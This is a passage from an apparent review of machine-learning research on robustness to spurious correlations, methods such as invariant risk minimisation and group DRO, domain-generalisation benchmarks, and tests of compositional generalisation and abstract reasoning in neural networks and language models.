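where |E| is the number of environments. Doubling the diversity therefore helps as much as quadrupling the number of environments. If the formula carried over to the cow example, training on countries where the background rule is right 60% and 90% of the time, instead of 80% and 90%, would reduce the pictures needed by a factor of nine.

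The condition on directions can be hard to meet. A spurious feature goes undetected if it never varies independently of the others, and the general version of the condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. With 20 features, 4 of them stable, that means 17 environments. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern.

Even when the data contain the answer, there may be no fast way to find it. Zhou and colleagues construct problems where exhaustive search finds the stable direction but no efficient algorithm can, assuming that a related search problem is as hard as they suppose, which is unproved. On small artificial problems, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Many practical cases are easier. If a feature's correlation with the label changes between environments, developers can identify that feature by calculating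 the correlation in each one.

Their tests on images agree with the theory about diversity. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, more diverse environments raised the accuracy of ordinary training on the worst-affected group from 54% to 76%. On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, that accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, but the backgrounds in the "diverse" setting were less misleading overall, so diversity may not explain the whole gain.

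### Is the algorithm at fault?

Classifiers trained on those bird photographs often tell water birds from land birds by the water behind them. Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether this is a failure of the learning algorithm or the best inference that the training data support. To decide, they consider what M^q would do with the same data. If M^q would avoid the mistake, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If M^q would make the same mistake, the mistake isn't a failure of the algorithm, and developers should work out what knowledge leads people to a better answer and supply it.

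Whether a learner is wrong to rely on the background depends on what information it has. If it has only the shuffled pictures of cows and camels, relying on the background is reasonable, because that rule is right more often. If the pictures are also labelled by country, the data show which rule is stable across countries, and an algorithm that can't use this information is ignoring relevant evidence. A learner with access to the web could also find out that cows are animals and that animals move around, so it would have little reason to classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

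If the algorithm is at fault, work on robustness can reasonably be counted as work on general AI. M^q is not specialised for photographs, so an algorithm that came closer to it should also learn other tasks from less data. If relying on the background was the best inference, new algorithms won't help, and developers need more varied environments or additional knowledge. More camera sites would probably produce only a better wildlife classifier. General knowledge about animals might also help with other tasks, but that benefit would come from the knowledge, not from the pursuit of robustness.

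Since nobody can run M^q, developers can only partly test this, by giving a stronger learner the same pictures and background information. If the stronger learner ignores the grass, the information was sufficient and the first algorithm was at fault. If it also relies on the grass, they still won't know, because an even better learner might have succeeded. They can rule that out only by proving that the data don't distinguish the two rules, as in Zhou and colleagues' case of environments with no diversity.

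## Do methods designed for robustness beat ordinary training?

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores which environment each example came from. Dozens of proposed methods use this information, and they are the most direct attempts to make a system learn stable concepts instead of shortcuts. Most have not reliably beaten carefully tuned ERM, though researchers disagree about whether the usual tests can detect an advantage.

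### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues used the cow example to motivate a method they call *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM). It splits a model into two parts. The first, Φ, turns a picture into a representation, a list of numbers that might record the animal's shape or the colour of the ground. The second, w, turns the representation into an answer. The aim is to find a representation for which the same w is the best choice in every training environment:

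minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

R^e is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. If Φ keeps only the background, a green background means a cow with 80% probability in the first country and 90% in the second. The two countries then need different classifiers, so the constraint excludes this representation. If Φ keeps only the shape, a cow-like shape means a cow with 82% probability in both countries, so the same classifier is best in both.

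Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this version very hard to solve. The practical version fixes w at the number 1, lets Φ produce the whole prediction, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (∂R^e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in environment e. The developers choose λ, which sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary accuracy.

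Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if a linear model's representation passes this test in enough training environments, and those environments differ sufficiently, it will pass in all environments. For a representation that reduces 20 features to four dimensions, the proof requires about 21 environments, though two were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

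They also link invariance to causation. If the environments include every valid intervention on the inputs, the only rule that stays invariant is the one based on the direct causes of the answer. If the environments vary in fewer ways, another rule can be more accurate and still reliable. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a constructed example. A rule based on the direct causes is wrong 20% of the time in every environment, because a hidden factor also affects the answer. A rule that also uses an unstable clue is wrong only 1% and 4% of the time in the two training environments, but 49% of the time in a new one. A third rule uses an effect of the answer, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. It is wrong 3% and 5% of the time in training and 4% in the new environment, because the way that effect arises is the same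 in all three. So a system can be robust to a limited set of changes without knowing the causes of what it predicts.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a task they built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

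The penalty's effect can be calculated in a simplified case where labels, colours and shapes are each +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error. The best prediction from colour alone is 0.6 times the colour in the first environment and 0.8 times the colour in the second. ERM on the pooled data uses 0.7, for a total loss of 1.02. The derivatives are then +0.14 and −0.14, because the predictions are too strong for the first environment and too weak for the second. The best prediction from shape is 0.5 times the shape in both environments, so its derivatives are zero, but its total loss is higher, at 1.50. The penalty on the colour rule is 0.039λ, so the shape rule has the lower penalised loss only if λ is above about 12.

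| Rule or network | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained with IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network trained with ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ERM network relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing once the colours reversed. IRM achieved most of the accuracy possible for a network that never saw colour. This is good evidence that a training method can remove a shortcut without anyone naming it in advance. But somebody still has to choose λ, and the obvious way is to hold back some images from the training environments and pick the setting that does best on them. Colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of those images and shape for only 75%, so this would select a λ too small to have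 any effect.

### Preparing for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss in the worst case instead of the average. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the general objective of this family of methods as

minimise over θ: sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ ℓ(f_θ(X), Y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and 𝒬 is the set of distributions the developers want to prepare for. In group DRO, 𝒬 contains every mixture of some known groups of examples. No mixture can have a higher loss than its worst group, so the training concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The method suits cases where the new environment contains the same groups in different proportions.

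Group DRO's success depends on how developers define the groups. If the groups in Coloured MNIST are the two training environments, the colour rule is right 80% of the time in its worse group and the shape rule 75%, so group DRO favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues point out more generally that, under some technical conditions, minimising the loss in the worst training environment is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the losses. Colour is more accurate than shape in both environments, so no choice of weights would favour shape.

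Developers can instead define four groups by colour and label. The colour rule is wrong on every image in two of the groups, while the shape rule is still right 75% of the time in all four, so group DRO favours shape. This works only because someone suspected colour and recorded it for each image.

When nobody has such labels, developers can try to estimate them, but this is risky. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes a dataset of follicle images on which models with similar validation scores had noticeably different test scores. Picking the model with the best validation score still worked when the group labels were correct, but with labels from an automatic method it was about as good as picking at random, possibly because that method had found a different spurious feature.

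### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent experiments had exaggerated the progress of such methods, so they built a common test, DomainBed. It contains seven image datasets, including Coloured MNIST, rotated digits and the camera-trap pictures. In another, PACS, a system might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons, then have to recognise dogs and guitars in sketches. They compared nine training methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, hiding one environment at a time and training on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

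Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing a method's settings. Developers can test each setting on held-back images from the training environments, or leave out one training environment at a time and test on that one. The third way uses images from the test environment itself. They do not accept this as a valid test, but it indicates how much better a method could do if developers knew how to choose its settings.

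| How the settings were chosen | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training environment at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

These are average accuracies over the seven datasets. No method beat ERM by more than a percentage point under any of the three procedures. On four datasets, their version of ERM also beat the best results they had found in earlier papers, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning, and training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images, and they stress that other methods might also improve with the same care.

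One large difference, on Coloured MNIST, does not show in the averages. With each of the three environments hidden in turn, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when settings were chosen using test images. When settings were chosen using the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. A developer without access to the new environment would therefore not have obtained IRM's advantage.

Later results follow a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), robustness methods clearly beat ERM on medical data only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they did poorly. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports on classifiers that use language models to detect malicious prompts. One lost 8.4 percentage points on unseen datasets, and seven remedies, most of them tried on that classifier, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and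 +0.7 points.

PACS scores have risen somewhat. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method. That method uses a mixture of experts, which sends different inputs through different sub-networks, so some of the gain may come from the architecture rather than from better use of the environments.

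Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves asked whether such datasets are realistic. They pointed out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a few labelled cartoons. This is an example of the narrower view of robustness, in which a system that fails in a new place just needs some data from there.

### Real shifts and pretrained networks

WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, uses shifts that arise in real applications. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of the datasets. In the first, a system learns to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 to 2018. It is scored on the region of the world where it does worst. The second contains animal photographs from camera traps in many countries, and the test photographs come from new traps. In the third, Camelyon17, a system has to decide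 whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The test patches come from a hospital absent from training, where staff stain and photograph the tissue differently. WILDS also includes online comments, which a system must classify as toxic or not even though toxicity correlates with mentions of particular groups of people.

Even when the shifts are realistic, most networks in these tests have already been trained on other data. Developers usually start with weights from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that these weights leak information about the test environments. To check, they compared adjusting the whole network with adjusting only its last layer, which leaves the ImageNet knowledge almost untouched and makes less use of the training environments. On Office-Home,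 a dataset of household and office objects, accuracy in new environments was 67.9% when they adjusted only the last layer and 65.5% when they adjusted the whole network. On the sketches in PACS, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, adjusting only the last layer gave 45.9% and adjusting the whole network gave 77.1%.

Adjusting only the last layer generally did comparatively well when the test pictures resembled ImageNet. The effect disappeared when the earlier training had used images without labels. This fits the explanation that the networks had already learned much of the test from ImageNet, but it isn't conclusive, because networks that have never seen labels may need more adjustment before they are useful. Yu and colleagues recommend starting from networks trained without labels, or training from scratch, and testing each model in several new environments. When they retested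 ten methods this way, the rankings changed.

Robustness is even harder to test in larger models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard tests have become too easy for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, possibly because its training data overlapped with the tests.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including ERM, and chose all settings using data from the training environments.

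| Task | ERM | Best special method | Network trained in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Actions filmed in kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults, where the best method gained more than eight points. However, the best method differed from task to task. The method that did best on the kitchen videos came last on motor faults, slightly behind ERM. Developers who had to pick a method before seeing the test results could not have counted on the gains in the table.

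They also tested large pretrained models without training them on these tasks. The largest version of CLIP they tested recognised 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, twenty points more than the best method designed for robustness. On the kitchen videos, the best pretrained model scored 39.7%, far below ERM. The web contains many cartoons and animal pictures but much less first-person video of cooking, so these results support the view that broad data can replace transfer, but also show that this stops working when the data includes too few examples similar to the task.

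### Does robustness follow ordinary accuracy?

If special methods add so little, perhaps a system becomes robust simply by getting better at its original task. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models, from old methods that compare each picture with its nearest neighbours to the deep networks of the day. They measured each model's accuracy on held-back data from the training distribution and on data from a different distribution, then plotted one against the other.

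In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models for ImageNet and a later test set built to the same recipe, and 98.4% for the satellite images. Changing a network's size, settings, length of training or number of training examples generally moved it along the line but not off it. The researchers called this pattern *accuracy on the line*. Theoretical bounds on error in a new environment allow far more scatter than this.

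The line usually lies below equality, so models still lose accuracy in the new environment, but the loss is predictable. This makes it possible to ask whether a model is more robust than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. *Effective robustness* is

accuracy in the new environment − β(accuracy in the old environment)

where β gives the accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose that for ordinary wildlife classifiers, accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% at old camera sites go with 60%, 75% and 85% at new ones. (These points form a straight line only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which Miller and colleagues use.) A classifier that scores 95% at old sites and 85% at new ones has an effective robustness of zero. One that scores 80% and 68% has an effective robustness of 8 points, although biologists would still prefer the first. Effective robustness is a way to detect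 whether a method does something besides raising accuracy in general, not a measure of which system to use.

This pattern has exceptions. On Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on tissue from a new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and heavily altering the training images only reduced it. Adding certain kinds of random noise to small photographs also broke the pattern. Earlier training on ImageNet put networks on a different line for the camera traps but not for the satellite images, so wider data increases effective robustness only in some cases.

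Accuracy on the line somewhat supports the narrower view, because it suggests that developers can often improve robustness by improving performance on the data they already have. It does not show whether either kind of accuracy helps a system learn a new task.

### Tests that cannot expose a shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute what these results mean. They argue that if accuracy in old and new environments rises together, the test can't show whether a model relies on spurious features, so it can't show whether removing them helps.

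The cow classifier illustrates why. The background rule is more accurate than the shape rule at home but far less accurate in the original third country. If the background matched in 84% of that country's pictures, the background rule would be more accurate there too, because the shape rule is right 82% of the time. Accuracy at home and accuracy abroad would then rise together, and a researcher who ranked models by their score in the new country would favour the one that relies on the background. A test exposes the shortcut only if the misleading correlation reverses or becomes much weaker. Salaudeen and colleagues derived precise conditions for this and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

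They then examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) had already noted that most DomainBed datasets have no explicit built-in link between environments and labels. Coloured MNIST has one, but it is too simple to represent real photographs.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images, but many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube can score well at hospitals that treat patients before taking the X-ray, yet miss undiagnosed patients. Adding more hospitals of the same kind to the test would not reveal this problem. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends that future tests look for natural interventions,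 such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

Defenders of ERM can reasonably reply that if most shifts in practice leave spurious features roughly as useful as before, ERM is usually the right choice, and a test that shows this isn't at fault. The critique also doesn't prove that IRM or group DRO would win on better tests. But it does undermine the inference from "special methods don't beat ERM on DomainBed" to "shortcuts don't matter".

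A second study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), weakens the reply. The researchers searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. The groups they found were coherent in content and sometimes made up more than half of the test set. That is hard to explain by chance, although a search like this will always find a few such images by chance. Models with higher ordinary accuracy can therefore do better on a test set as a whole but worse on many of the images in it.

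### Shortcuts in models trained on the web

Even a model that has learned from billions of web pictures, including cows on beaches, can apparently still be misled by spurious features. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that can answer questions about images). They gave it about 56,000 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature, such as taking a person walking with ski poles to be skiing.

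For each of these, the researchers generated new pictures with and without the suspected feature. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was less accurate by 30 percentage points or more when the feature was present. Their test, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original questions and ten artificial pictures for each.

All 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original questions. The best scored 37.9%, although the models answered between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions correctly. Part of this gap comes from how the test was made, because it uses only original questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and models with similar training tend to make similar errors. GPT-4o itself scored only 15.3%. The artificial pictures are a somewhat fairer test, and the best model on them, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so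 these scores do not describe the models of late 2026.

The training experiments are more relevant to general concept use. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models on artificial pictures covering some of the spurious features and tested them on the others. Accuracy on the original questions for the unseen features rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for a Llama model from Meta, and from 35.2% to 78.4% for a Qwen model from Alibaba. They conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring distracting cues and attending to the whole scene. If so, the skill is not limited to known shortcuts, as the broader view of robustness predicts.

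However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. Yang and colleagues think the models had relied on shortcuts to answer some ordinary questions correctly. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. Every question in SpuriVerse has a tempting wrong answer, so this habit would also raise accuracy on unseen features, but it would lower accuracy wherever the obvious answer is correct. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions, but also reduced the gain on unseen features. Training Qwen on the original questions alone, without the artificial pictures, raised its accuracy on unseen features by only about ten points but did not lower its accuracy on ordinary questions. This smaller gain is therefore better evidence of improved understanding.

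### How far this supports the narrower view

The comparisons with ERM are evidence against the hope that developers can reliably get models to learn stable concepts by changing the training objective. Broad data has produced larger gains where it covers the new environment, as with CLIP and the cartoon figures, which is what we would expect if robustness were an engineering goal. But Coloured MNIST and the chest tube example show that high accuracy on familiar data does not protect a model when a misleading feature's link to the label reverses, and more data with the same misleading feature would not help.

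None of these studies measured whether the more robust system learned a new task faster, but Camelyon17 would be convenient for testing this. Researchers could train many networks of the same design on the same tissue images and select pairs that are equally accurate on the training hospitals but differ widely in accuracy on the new one. They could then test which network in each pair learns a different task faster, such as estimating how many cells a patch contains.

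## Can neural networks apply known concepts in new combinations?

A system could pass most of the tests so far by ignoring whatever was new, but that fails when a new combination of familiar parts changes the answer. A person who knows "jump" and "twice" knows what to do on first hearing "jump twice". A system that needs examples of "jump twice" lacks a concept of "twice" that applies to every action. Testing compositional generalisation is therefore the most direct way to find out whether a system can use concepts generally.

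### An old argument about neural networks

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that people who have one ability also have certain related ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". This is easy to explain for a system that manipulates symbols, because it stores "saw" as a relation with two places, and any name can fill either. A neural network might learn to handle one sentence without the other, so even if it handles both, its design doesn't explain why.

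Gary Marcus later gave a more specific version, which *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with family trees. Suppose a network stores each person as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until adding those for "parent of" to Alice's gives roughly those of her child Bob, and adding them to Bob's gives roughly those of his child Charlie. Adding "parent of" twice to Alice's numbers then gives roughly Charlie's, so the network seems to understand grandparents. But it has no fitted numbers for David, Eve and Frank, who belong to another family, so it can't apply the rule to them. The problem affects only networks that store people or things in this way. Rocha and colleagues describe a network with a separate memory that applies simple rules to new items.

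### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with an experiment called SCAN. A network has to translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time.

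After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on just 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy. In another test, the training data included "jump" on its own many times, but no combinations containing it. The other verbs appeared both alone and in all their combinations, such as "run" and "run twice". The best network got 1.2% of the "jump" combinations right.

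The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the network had been trained on longer sequences that included it. The remaining errors were still strange. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Adding training commands that combined "jump" with other words helped gradually, though someone who understood "twice" wouldn't need them. With eight such commands in training, accuracy on the others was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%.

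Other researchers doubted that SCAN measures what it should. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that very simple models can do well on it without compositional generalisation. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) adds that the command already spells out the steps, so a network never has to work out how to achieve a goal. The same criticism applies to COGS, a later test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Passing such tests therefore proves less than it seems to, though failing them is still informative. Early transformers scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of COGS sentence and 16–35% on new ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

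### Practising with words that change their meaning

In ordinary training "jump" always means the same thing, so a network can memorise how people use it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, prevented this by training a transformer on a long series of small episodes in which the meanings of words change. Each episode contains examples that show what the words mean, followed by a new command. The network has to infer the meanings from the examples and combine them. Learning to learn from examples in this way is called *meta-learning*.

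The table shows accuracy on SCAN. Dashes mark scores that Lake and Baroni did not report.

| Test commands | Best recurrent network (2017) | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "around right" | – | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | – | 0% |

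The two transformers have the same architecture, so the architecture doesn't prevent a network from using "jump" in new combinations. But the meta-learning network got every longer command wrong and failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the command is new. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network does poorly on rules even slightly outside its training data, and Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, object that such systems succeed only under a very narrow definition of the task. The result fits the view that broad training data can replace transfer, since Lake and Baroni trained the network on one kind of recombination and it didn't learn the other kinds as well.

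They also tested 25 people on an invented language, in which "dax fep" might mean three red circles. After studying 14 examples, the participants interpreted new phrases correctly 80.7% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make the kinds of mistakes people make, about as often. The best of their networks made no mistakes when it always gave its most likely answer. People are evidently less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument implies, so occasional errors can't show that a machine lacks a concept.

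SCAN is no longer much use for testing large language models. According to *ORDER* (2026), they mostly succeed on it because its rules appear in their training text. They may also have learned to combine words in general, but SCAN results can't show which explanation is right. *ORDER* therefore uses a fictitious world in which familiar colours and shapes interact by invented laws, so that no model can have read about them.

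### Must a system compute the rule exactly?

Rocha and colleagues think that the failures on new people and on longer sequences have a common cause. By their criterion, a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for that input is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process and preserve its relations for every admissible input. For squaring, a program that multiplies a number by itself meets this criterion, but a network fitted to points on the curve x² does not, however small its error on those points.

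Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network can only produce curves made of straight segments, and beyond its training data it extends the last segment. If it learned x² between −3 and 3, it will predict about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with smoother units on the same curve, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. The function |x| consists of two straight lines, so networks can extend it with almost no error. Whether a network fails therefore depends on whether it can represent the rule, as the criterion predicts.

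The argument about combinations concerns chains of steps. Suppose stage k of a calculation adds an error of at most ε_k, and stage j can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of L_j. The error after n stages is then at most

Σ_{k≤n} ε_k · Π_{j>k} L_j

If every stage in a chain is exact, the total error is zero, however long the chain. Otherwise, each stage passes its error on to the next. For example, if each stage doubles the angle of a pointer on a dial and adds an error of one ten-thousandth of a turn, the error is too small to notice after one stage. After 12 stages it has grown to 0.41 of a turn, and the pointer faces almost opposite to the correct direction. If each stage halved the angle instead, the error would never exceed two ten-thousandths of a turn.

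This proves that exact steps combine safely, but not that approximate ones must fail, and Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion "is not a theorem". The argument also has a gap for language models, which can write down their intermediate results as words or digits. If an error is too small to change which digit the model writes, the next step starts from an exact value and the errors don't accumulate. Rocha and colleagues would reply that the boundary between digits is itself fitted to the training data, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for unfamiliar inputs. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the model will fail on them.

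Their experiments use small networks, not language models. In the most detailed one, the target was the wavy surface sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points close to the centre and test points further out. An ordinary network had an error of 2.33 on the distant points. Networks built from sine waves fitted the training points much better, but their errors on the distant points were still 1.10 to 1.31, worse than always answering zero, which would have kept the error below 1. A search through formulas found the right one, which works at any distance. The researchers had included sine among the search's building blocks, and when they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula.

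Rocha and colleagues also cite an experiment, closer to current practice, that used Chollet's ARC puzzles. Researchers trained two models of the same design on the same puzzles, one to write a program for each puzzle's rule and the other to predict the answer directly. The program-writing model was better at precise calculations and at combining several concepts, while the model that predicted answers directly was better at vaguer, perceptual concepts.

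### Adding explicit rules

*Neurosymbolic* systems combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. For example, the network might recognise the digits in a picture and leave the addition to a program. The review *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, November 2026) treats the idea that these systems generalise better as a hypothesis with some encouraging results. One system learned sorting and reasoning about graphs (networks of linked points) on small problems and then solved larger ones. Another did better than purely neural systems when it went from short to long numbers in addition, and from few to many disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs.

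All of these tasks required the system to handle examples longer or larger than those it was trained on, which Lake and Baroni's meta-learning failed to do. But the rules of addition help only with addition, and Rocha and colleagues observe that in most successful systems a person had supplied the crucial structure. Chollet would give the designers part of the credit. To become more general in this way, a system would have to find its own rules in each new domain.

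Explicit rules don't ensure that the network learns the intended meaning of each symbol. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Both require the car to stop, so the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights without any visible effect on its driving. If developers then reuse that network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians either. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. As with the grass behind the cow, the system is right for a reason that doesn't hold everywhere, but here the network has mislearned a concept that the rules use.

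### Right answers from the wrong rule

A puzzle in ARC shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving one puzzle that involves counting doesn't show that the solver can count, because another rule may give the same answer. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore tests each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles that have three test grids each. For sameness, the solver has to keep only objects of the same shape in one puzzle, keep lines that point the same way in another, and compare the two halves of the grid in a third. Average human accuracy was between 83% and 97% for every concept, while OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time, scored between 3% and 33%.

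Two years later the best models had caught up with people, and Melanie Mitchell's group tested whether the models were using the intended concepts. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each for its rule as well as its answer. With grids written as numbers, o3 got up to 77% right on the first attempt, compared with 73% for people. The researchers then judged every rule from one set of runs by hand. About 27% of correct answers from both o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without using the intended concept, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

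In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it fails on a row of colours numbered 5, 2 and 7, where the middle colour is 2 and the rule returns 5. The code numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the colours would also break the rule.

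The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the people saw coloured pictures and couldn't have used code numbers. Nobody has tested people on grids of numbers. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules. A model might not have used the rule it stated, though in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the answer followed from the stated rule. Newer models have replaced all three. None of this changes the main lesson, that a correct answer in a new case does not prove that the model used the concept.

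A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model missed the rule. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it answered only 29% correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often got the size of the grid wrong, so it could identify the rule and still draw the result incorrectly.

### Testing one rule many times

Because one correct answer may prove little, researchers can test a model's grasp of a rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used 400 older ARC puzzles and had models apply each puzzle's rule in five ways: write a program for it, judge whether pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the correct standard answer for 63–89% of the puzzles but passed all five tests for only 21–58%. Gemini and Claude had similar standard scores,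 but Gemini passed all five tests for 58% of the puzzles and Claude for 38%.

Some of the drop comes from requiring the model to pass several tests, since a model that passes each test 90% of the time would pass five independent ones only 59% of the time. To account for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least one test in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2% when given five repetitions of one kind of test. Most of these failures therefore reflect general unreliability, and only a small part comes from having to use the rule in a different way.

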